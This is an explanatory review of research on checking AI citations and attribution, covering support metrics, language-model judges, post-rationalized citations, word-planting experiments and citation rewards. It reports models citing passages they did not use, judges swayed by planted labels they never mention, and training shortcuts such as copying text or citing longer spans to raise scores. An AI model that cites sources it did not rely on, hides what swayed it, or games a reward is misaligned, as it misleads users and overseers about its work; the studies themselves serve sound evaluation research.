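The MNLI classifier was the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. LFQA contributes only 168 examples, so BERTScore's lead of 0.058 over MiniCheck there could be due to chance, but its lead of 0.378 over the MNLI classifier is far too large for that.

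BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so it has no separate step that checks whether a claim follows from the evidence. It probably did well on LFQA because supported sentences there resemble their evidence more closely than unsupported ones do. Plain word overlap also did well on LFQA, at 0.802. On VitaminC, where small edits can change the right answer, both metrics dropped to about 0.6. A surface cue can therefore predict human labels very well on one dataset without measuring support.

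Word overlap is a weaker cue when errors are small changes to good answers. In financial question answering, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that faithful answers originally scored about 0.21 higher on word overlap than hallucinated ones, but the gap shrank to 0.05 when the hallucinations were made by editing correct answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examines whether the parameter values a model fills in come from its conversation with a user. More than half of the invented values also appeared somewhere in the conversation. Simple string matching had an AUROC of 0.670 on familiar data and 0.731 on unfamiliar data, while a trained detector scored 0.966 and 0.925, so at least in this setting, the detector had learned more than which words were present.

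The results on dialogue are also encouraging. Ding and colleagues ran the eight metrics on 11,466 responses from BEGIN. The MNLI classifier reached 0.890 overall and MiniCheck 0.883, compared with 0.766 for word overlap. The margin was largest on TopicalChat, where MiniCheck scored 0.877 and word overlap 0.668. In *TRUE*, word overlap had beaten an entailment classifier on the 2021 version of BEGIN. One likely reason for the reversal is that Ding and colleagues left out the generic responses, which word overlap can reject easily.

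### Why the entailment classifier failed on LFQA

Ding and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they weakened several explanations. Long answers alone are not enough to cause it, because the same classifier did well on HAGRID, which also has long answers. The problem is also not common to all classifiers trained on entailment, since on LFQA the FEVER classifier scored 0.720 and MiniCheck, whose training also included entailment data, scored 0.852. Letting the MNLI classifier read twice as much text did not help.

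Evidence length is a better candidate. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words in about 14 sentences, while AttributedQA's averages 103 words in about four. A classifier trained on sentence pairs may struggle to combine information from many sentences, a skill MiniCheck's training data was designed to teach. But within LFQA, longer evidence lowered the MNLI classifier's score by only 0.06. The classifier also still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA when the evidence was of similar length. Length may contribute, but something else about the datasets must also matter.

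### What a wrong choice of metric costs

Ding and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the score of the best available metric on a dataset and the score of the one chosen. If the best metric scores 0.90 and the chosen one 0.75, the regret is 0.15. A developer who has no labels for a new dataset might naturally pick the metric with the best average on other datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by holding out each of the four AttributionBench datasets in turn. The individual rows below follow from their published scores.

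| Dataset held out | Metric chosen from the other three | Its score | Best score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment (MNLI) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The rule has a high average regret of 0.172, but both large regrets came from choosing BERTScore or the MNLI classifier. Using MiniCheck on all four datasets would have given an average regret of only 0.044 and a maximum of 0.058.

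That comparison benefits from hindsight, because the rule chose MiniCheck in only two of the four cases. But a second test on eight more datasets supports MiniCheck, with an average regret of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.099.

The researchers conclude that no metric transfers, meaning that none stays within the margin of error of the best one on every dataset. This strict criterion makes MiniCheck seem less useful than it is. For a developer with no labelled data, MiniCheck is a much safer default than the other seven metrics, though its low score on ExpertQA shows that it may still be nearly useless on a particular dataset.

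### Prompting a language model as a judge

Many developers now prompt a general language model instead of using a trained checker. Ding and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a question, one sentence from an answer, and the evidence that the sentence cited. They instructed it to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, where 1 meant that the evidence directly supported every factual element, 0 meant that the evidence was unrelated or contradicted the claim, and 0.50 meant that the model was truly unsure.

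| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the eight metrics | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.618 | 0.577 |

The judge scored well above chance on every dataset, and its biggest advantage was on ExpertQA, where all eight metrics were weak. It cost about 100 times as much to run. The comparison is rough because the judge received only 120 examples per dataset and 15% of its answers contained no usable score. Counting those answers as 0.50 lowers its results by 0.02 to 0.03. Its score on LFQA may be too low, however, because it saw at most 1,500 characters of evidence and LFQA's evidence is usually longer.

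Judges can also read the conversation history and apply instructions about what counts as a good reply. On CHARP, where the right reply often depends on earlier turns, Ghaddar and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo agreed closely with human raters, though they gave it a reference reply. In Ramprasad and Wallace's editing experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the six metrics whose scores consistently rose after real corrections and changed little after harmless edits.

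Clearer instructions help less than one might expect. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to verify a claim step by step, to be stricter about details, and to draw the necessary inferences. These prompts mostly replaced wrongly accepted claims with wrongly rejected ones. Adding the user's question to the prompt did not help either, because the model sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question.

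### Judges that use their own knowledge

A judge's own knowledge of the subject can also distort its scores when the source is wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia articles that had been altered to contain a false claim. An altered article supports a summary that repeats the false claim, but not one that gives the true fact. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases with altered articles, compared with 0.2% with unaltered ones. Altering the articles also narrowed the gap between its average scores for supported and unsupported summaries. Some graders in the work of Valjakka and colleagues confused support with truth in the same way.

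A second judge is only a partial safeguard. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 examples as attributable or not. The models' agreement with each other was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. The models may make the same mistakes, or the human labels may reflect information that the models did not receive.

A judge's accuracy may also depend on which model wrote the answers. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. They warned that this figure might be too optimistic because New Bing also ran on GPT-4.

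### Planted cues that judges rarely mention

Surface cues also influence language-model judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two responses and briefly give a reason. They used 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of creative texts. They placed false labels after the responses, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

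The size of the effect is the change in how often a judge chose the first response. If it chose the first response in 65 of 100 pairs when that response had the "2025" label, and in 35 when it had the "1950" label, the effect would be 30 percentage points. The researchers also counted how often the stated reason mentioned the label. These are some of the results:

| Label favored | Judge | Texts | Effect (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
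|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | GPT-4o | explanations | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 over 1950 | Qwen3-235B | explanations | 32 | 57% |
| 2025 over 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | creative | 71 | 0% |
| educated over uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | creative | 74 | 13% |
| human over language model | GPT-4o | explanations | 6 | 0% |
| male over female author | GPT-4o | explanations | 2 | 0% |

Labels for date and education often had large effects, while those for gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent ones. Across labels and judges, the average effect was about 18 points for explanations and 23 for creative texts. The judges mentioned the label in their reasons in about 10% of cases for explanations and 2% for creative texts. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between explanations, yet the label hardly changed its choices. Whether a judge mentions a cue is therefore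 poor evidence of whether the cue affected its choice.

These experiments tested judgments of general quality, not support. A date or an author's education can be a sensible clue to whether an explanation is reliable, but neither should matter when the only question is whether a supplied text backs a claim. The effects could be smaller in a support check, where the judge is given the evidence. The six models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A support judge can still be tested the same way, by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes, since its stated reasons may not reveal the influence.

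### When judges disagree about citations

Much of the disagreement between checkers comes from how strict they are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) compared five checkers on citations in AI-written answers about scientific literature. The most lenient checker found about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest found about 18%. Those two figures come from different answering systems, but the rate still varied threefold to sixfold between checkers on the same answers.

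The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, from Yue and colleagues | 90% | 54% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 0.87 |
| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa) | 25% | 97% | 0.90 |

The three had nearly the same AUROC, so they were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, but they had different thresholds for accepting a claim. The entailment classifier rejected three quarters of the supported claims, so many of the citations it flagged in the AI-written answers were probably fine.

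On 300 citations from those answers, the same three checkers largely agreed about which were supported (0.90 to 0.96) but not about which to flag (0.27 to 0.30). Agreement on flags is twice the number of citations that both checkers flag, divided by the total number of flags. If one checker flags 10 citations and another flags 30, including all of those 10, their agreement is only 2 × 10 / 40 = 0.5. Differences in strictness, rather than in how the checkers rank the citations, can therefore explain part of the low agreement on flags.

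### Setting the cut-off with human labels

Goo and colleagues propose anchoring the cut-off to cases that people have labelled, instead of trusting a checker's default or letting several checkers vote. The method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Collect n citations known to be unsupported and score them with the checker, where a low score means little support.
2. Choose the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, α.
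3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.10, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99. The chance that it falls at or below the 90th score is therefore 90%. This works for any checker, though reaching 90% with a poor one means flagging many good citations.

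The method worked as intended when the new cases resembled the labelled ones. The researchers set the cut-off using QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, where each unsupported example paired a claim with a different passage from the same paper. A cut-off meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught 90% on other QASA examples. It caught only 37% on SciFact, where the passage paired with an unsupported claim is usually on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

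This also affects the estimate of how much work the method would create. With the QASA cut-off, people would need to review only about 3% to 6% of the citations from the two literature systems tested, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, but that cut-off missed most of the harder errors. Resetting it with examples like those in SciFact restores the 90% target but leaves people more citations to review. The developer of a document-based chatbot would likewise need labelled mistakes from that chatbot, including the plausible ones that are hardest to find.

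## Citations to passages the model did not use

A checker such as MiniCheck can test whether a cited passage supports a statement, but not whether the model got the statement from that passage. A model may produce an answer from what it learned in training, then cite whichever passage agrees with it. The citation is correct, but it misleads the reader about where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization.

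A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Under their definition, it is faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the statement. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case below.

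| How the model reached its answer | Document cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the answer in document 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| It knew the answer and found that document 1 agrees | 1 | yes | no |
| It knew the answer and found the word "Berlin" in document 2 | 2 | no | no |

The first two rows produce exactly the same text, so no comparison of the statement with the document can separate them.

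The difference may matter little to a reader who opens document 1 and finds the sentence about Berlin, which is good evidence for the claim however the model produced it. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about law and medicine, where the documents are hard to read and people may trust a citation without checking it. Changes to documents also create a practical risk. If a firm cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that had been answering from memory may keep answering "30 days" and citing the refund page. A test of correctness would have given no warning, because the citations were correct until the page changed.

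### Citations added afterwards

Some systems write the whole answer without seeing any documents and search for supporting ones later. Those documents cannot have influenced the answer, so every citation is unfaithful by definition. Other systems show the model some documents, let it write an answer without citations, and then run a separate search for support. Wallat and colleagues class these citations as unfaithful by design too, which is slightly too strong. The separate search could happen to return a document that the model had used, although nothing in the method makes this likely.

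A model can also write its citations along with the answer. These citations may be faithful, though there is no guarantee.

Citations are often more correct when they are added after the answer is written than when they are written with it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets. On ALCE, a collection of questions for testing citations, the most advanced method that added citations afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that wrote them with the answer. Its correctness score, which combines precision and recall, was also higher (42% against 21%). Results were mixed on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where citations written with the claim scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the reference citations, while those added afterwards scored 75% and covered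 74%.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the response is written in high-stakes applications, where Wallat and colleagues most want citations to be faithful. Both positions are reasonable, because adding citations afterwards suits a reader who will check the passages, while faithful citations suit one who wants to know what the model relied on.

### Planting words in another passage

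To test citations that a model writes with its answer, Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

1. The model receives a question and five Wikipedia passages, and writes an answer with citations.
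2. The researchers take a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), such as "Emperor penguin". They append it to another passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

Wallat and colleagues added a name or a short phrase to a passage, with no facts around it. Command R+ still cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, in 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The researchers conclude that post-rationalization is probably common.

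Command R+ is an awkward example of a model that cites as it writes, because with Cohere's prompt it predicts which documents are relevant, decides which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the version with citations. The test still applies, but a model that writes each citation only once might behave differently.

Wallat and colleagues also point out that the test implicitly assumes the added words do not change where the model gets its answer. They did not look inside the model to check.

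### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

In September 2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer only from five numbered passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, which comes from the article on Ledger and mentions the role. Passage 4 was the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

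Passage 1 was still there and supported the answer, but Passage 4 did not support it even with the added words, because the fragment ends before it gives Ledger's role. Khan and Bhuyan suggest that the familiar wording would reassure a reader who checked the new citation. The citation is incorrect and probably unfaithful, so a careful reader should reject it.

### The control without planted words

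A raw count of citations to the altered passage can mislead, because the model might have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each run with a control that leaves out the planted words:

effect of planting = rate with the planted words − rate without them

In their main test, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Removing the words restores the original input exactly. The model always picked its most likely next word, so the same input gives the same answer, and that answer did not cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims with the planted words and for none without them:

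52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%

The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which also use Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers.

A weakness of this control is that all the cases started at zero, so any disturbance to the answer could only raise the count. Four unrelated words might also have moved some citations. Another problem is that the chosen passage may already have supported the claim. The model could cite only one passage per sentence, and for 37% of the Natural Questions items all five passages came from a single document. When two passages support a claim equally well, a small edit might change which one the model cites without either citation being wrong.

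Another variant largely avoids both problems. Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, then ran the model with and without the planted words. Without them, the four models in the study cited the replacement passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. With them, the Qwen model cited it for 40 of 371 claims (10.8%) on Natural Questions. On HAGRID, Qwen cited it for 37 of 433 claims (8.5%) with the words and 4 (0.9%) without, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Little besides the planted words could prompt a citation to an unrelated passage, so this variant is the better evidence that matching words can cause one.

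### A raw rate of 79% to 90%

The control matters most when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. Suppose an answer about *The Dark Knight* names Ledger in one sentence, citing passage 1, and the director in another, citing passage 3. The researchers then plant words about Ledger in passage 3. If the model repeats its original answer with the same citations, a count of answers that cite passage 3 anywhere would include it, even though no citation has changed.

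Counted that way, the Qwen model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the planted words, it cited the passage in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected only passages that the answer already cited. The effect of planting is therefore negative, at 10 to 21 points. But a rate that starts at 100% can't rise, only fall, when the answer changes, so the drop doesn't mean that planting discourages citations.

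Counting only citations attached to the claim itself gives a more sensible 11% to 20%. Three of the four datasets had few usable questions for this variant, so those figures are rough. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted statement, so the same problem may not affect their 55%.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

The two headline figures come from the same kind of passage, one that the model retrieved but did not cite. Nearly everything else differs:

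| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 7 billion |
| Planted text | the cited statement, usually 2–4 tokens | the four consecutive words with the most letters |
| Citations allowed | several per statement | one per sentence |
| Cases counted | answers that repeated the old statement | all claims |

The last row alone can't explain the gap. Command R+ repeated the old statement in 63% to 70% of its new answers. Even if none of the other answers cited the altered passage, the citation rate across all cases would still be about 36% to 40%.

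The rule on citations may matter more. Command R+ could cite the altered passage alongside its original citation, whereas the Qwen model had to replace one with the other. Adding a second citation is a smaller mistake, and sometimes not a mistake if the second passage was relevant. The two studies' results are much closer for random passages, at 12% and 10.8% on Natural Questions. This could be a coincidence, given how much the set-ups differ, but the studies disagree widely only on passages that had some connection to the question.

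### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan's other aim was to find out whether training a model to answer correctly also improves its citations. Search agents are models that run their own searches before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference. Three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, started from the same Qwen model, which makes it a natural baseline. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a retrieved but uncited passage:

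| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it was not significant in two further checks.

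The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. That is half the 14% rate of moved citations, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement of a third. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, which only just excludes a halving.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested the agents under unfamiliar conditions, giving them fixed passages instead of letting them search so that every model had the same evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, and the test covers only the questions each model answered. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own documents. Still, the lack of a large improvement is unsurprising, because a reward for a correct final answer does not depend on which passage the model cites.

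### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan interpret their result to mean that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia, but this does not follow directly from the experiment. The Ledger case shows that the second citation, to the cartoon, was bad. It does not show whether the first citation was also unfaithful.

The model gave the same answer before and after the edit, and its input included the Ledger article both times. If the model kept track of which passage its answer came from, four words in a plot summary should not have changed the citation. The model must therefore choose citations at least partly by matching words. Its first citation would then have been right only because the best-matching passage also contained the answer.

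A look inside another model gives this argument some support. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the activity of individual internal components from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence:

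score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

In an invented example, the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after copying the component's activity. The score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying restored half of the effect.

Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences. Amplifying the components that favored citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may be a partly separate process that runs alongside answering.

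They did not map how the model produces its answers, so the separation is still a hypothesis. The design also favors name matching, because the irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences of the same form and a matching name was enough to identify a useful document. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

The best argument against calling the citation unfaithful is that, under the definition, a citation is faithful if the document supported and influenced the statement, however the model chose what to cite. If the model took Ledger's name from passage 1, then its citation of passage 1 was faithful, even if it found the passage again by matching words. Similarly, a person who finds a source again by searching for a remembered phrase still cites the right source.

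Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise another objection. Planting puts the words of the claim in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite that passage because it was following that instruction. This is not convincing in the Ledger case, where the fragment is incomplete, but four words can sometimes contain the whole answer. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often that happened.

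### Changing the answer in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether answers come from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, they took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeats the old number, it is answering from memory, and if it gives the new one, it is following the passages.

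Qwen2.5-7B answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967 when the passages it was given were edited to show that year. But when passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it answered 1037 from memory and still cited those passages.

On ASQA, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Khan and Bhuyan tested. In 191 of the 220 cases where this model could produce the original number without any passages, it still followed the edited passages, so this ability is poor evidence that it answered from memory.

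These results make it unlikely that most of the citations that moved in the planting test belonged to answers from memory. They don't rule it out, because the studies used different datasets and prompts, and neither study included both tests on the same claims. Running both tests on the same claims could show whether the citations that move belong to answers that ignore the passages.

The editing test also has problems. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the titles of the passages, so a model could still read the true date there. Correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. It was 4.6% for dates two to five years off and 16.3% for dates 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the passage. Because the edit changes every passage that contains the number, the test can show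 that an answer depended on the passages, but not that it depended on the cited one.

Its clearest finding is that the four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to answers they took from the passages. A citation is therefore not evidence that the model used a source.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers detected the answers from memory no better than chance, and they argue that any check of support must fail in this way. Their data point to a narrower conclusion. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the stated number, so a careful checker should have rejected all 35 citations, but the classifiers missed the contradiction in the text. The broader argument does hold for unedited passages that agree with what the model remembers, as in the Berlin example.

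The evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words is good. The 14% is not an estimate of the share of unfaithful citations, which could be lower or higher, because some citations that moved may have been faithful at first and some that stayed may not have been. For example, a model that answers "Berlin" from memory and cites document 1 because its words match best might well keep that citation when someone adds "Berlin" to another passage.

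### Training that rewards citations

If rewarding correct answers does not improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. Most methods that do this have a language model judge whether the cited text supports the statement, so they reward the correctness of the citation.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, first on examples written by GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded reports that were judged to meet criteria set for each question, with an additional reward for citations. It raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark of scientific questions that takes citation quality into account. The researchers attribute the improvement to the criteria for each question. The citation reward may have contributed little, because the results were comparable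 when they split one training run in two and kept that reward in only one branch.

Rewarding a model for supported statements can also encourage copying, since copied text is nearly always supported. Shao and colleagues mention that a model can raise its citation precision by copying word for word, and they have a separate language model write new criteria during training that can penalize this. The citation judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) seems more likely to reward copying, because its prompt describes a fully supported statement and its source as "almost identical". A good paraphrase could therefore score lower than a near-copy, a fault the older metrics also had.

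*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a reward in which a judge checks whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. A model could pass this check by citing every document it retrieved, so the judge also deducts points for irrelevant citations.

Other results are more encouraging, at least for correctness. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a search agent for supporting each step towards its answer with a correct citation, and reports better results on several benchmarks than training on the final answer alone. *MCite-RL* (2026), on visual documents, found that citation precision rose slightly and then levelled off without a citation reward, and rose further with one. The small rise fits Khan and Bhuyan's result, because citations can become more accurate without becoming more faithful.

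One method rewards influence instead of judged support. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how probable the model finds its own statement when it sees only the cited sentences, and how probable when it sees everything except them:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

If these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.05, the reward is log(0.50/0.05) = 2.3. If the model remembers the answer, it may still give the statement a probability of 0.40 without the cited sentences, and the reward falls to log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22. These invented numbers show why the reward comes closer to the definition of faithfulness than a judge of support does.

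The researchers sampled ten possible citations for each statement and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, this raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.9. Sampling ten citations again after training and keeping the best one raised the score to 79.1.

GPT-4o assigned those scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the reported improvement is in correctness, although the method rewards influence. The training also compares different citations for the same statement, so it can teach the model to cite the most influential sentences available, but not to stop answering from memory.

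In Chuang and colleagues' training data, the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned the shortcut of citing more text. On one dataset, its score fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5 afterwards. When the researchers padded the shorter citations in the training data with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer indicated which citations scored highest, the model's score rose to 71.5.

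Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a reward. During training, a program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalize the model if its citation moved to that passage. This would take little compute and need no judge, but they have not tried it. In their experiments, the planted words always came at the end of a passage and were often an incomplete sentence. A model trained against such plants might learn only to ignore fragments at the end of a passage, so the words would have to vary in position and form.

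## Measuring which passages a response depends on

The planting experiments show that a model's citations can point to the wrong passage, so a developer needs other evidence to find out which passage a response depended on. Support checkers can't provide this evidence. Other methods involve deleting parts of the source or examining the model's internal calculations.

### Removing sentences at random

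If a response depends on a passage, it should become less probable when that passage is missing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Split the source into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of them, giving each sentence a one-in-two chance of staying, and calculate how probable the model finds its original response given the rest. Do this at least 32 times.
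3. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and are easier to fit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant sentences to zero.
5. Read each sentence's weight as its influence on the response.

Suppose a user asks when New York's boroughs became one city, and the model answers "1898". Passage A gives the date of the merger, passage B mentions that voters approved it in 1894, and passage C describes the Hudson River. The probabilities below are invented, and passage C does not affect them.

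| Passages present | Probability of "1898" | Log-odds (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A only | 0.88 | 2 |
| B only | 0.27 | −1 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −2 |

With each letter standing for 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not, these numbers fit

log-odds = −2 + 4A + 1B + 0C

so A has four times the influence of B, and C has none. (LASSO would shrink the weights of A and B slightly.) Three passages allow only eight combinations, but real sources allow far too many to try. In one of the paper's examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a source of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. The number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k the number that matter.

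Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. In the invented example, deleting A lowers it by log 0.95 − log 0.27 = 1.26. The other makes new random deletions and checks whether the weights predict the order of their effects. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tried, including deleting one sentence at a time. Both tests use the effect of deletion as the ground truth for influence, so they can't show whether deletion measures influence well.

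### Comparing predictions with and without the source

A second method, MIRAGE, looks inside the model. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first look for the words in a response that depend on the documents. At each word, they compare the model's predictions with the documents (P) and without them (Q), over every possible next word w:

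shift = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

If "1898" has a probability of 0.95 with the documents and 0.12 without them, and all other words count as a single alternative, the shift is 1.82. For the word "in", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the shift is 0.003. These probabilities are also invented, but a difference like this is why MIRAGE would trace "1898" and ignore "in".

The second step finds the word the model would have written without the documents, say "1895". MIRAGE then uses gradients to calculate how much a tiny change to each source word's internal representation would alter the gap between the probabilities of "1898" and "1895". It keeps the source words with the largest effects, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents they came from.

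Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's results with human labels for 1,144 examples in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the labels 83.4% of the time on average, or 86.7% after its cut-off was tuned on 142 labelled examples. A large entailment classifier reached 84.2% with English translations and 68.0% without them. However, the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether MIRAGE identifies the documents that influenced it. A model can answer from memory even when a document supports the answer, and a perfect measure of influence would then disagree with the label.

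One of the paper's examples shows how easily a document's support for a claim can be confused with its influence on the response. The document explains that entering a code on the keypad stops the siren after someone accidentally sets off an alarm. The model wrote that entering the code prevents false alarms. Both the model's own citation and the entailment classifier credited the document, probably because the wording is so similar, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have taken the code and the keypad from the document and misread it, in which case a measure of influence should have identified the document. Deleting the document and recalculating the probability of the response would help show whether the response depended on it.

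### Attention, and when to withhold a sentence

As a language model produces each word, attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier word. Each of the model's many attention heads has its own weights, which the model already calculates to generate text. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used these weights in *From Attribution to Abstention* to check summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations.

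The ClinTrace method averages attention weights over all heads and assigns each word of a summary to the source sentence that receives the most attention. Each summary sentence then cites every source sentence to which enough of its words were assigned. The same weights give a groundedness score, which is high when attention is concentrated on one source sentence and low when it is spread over many. ClinTrace can withhold the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review.

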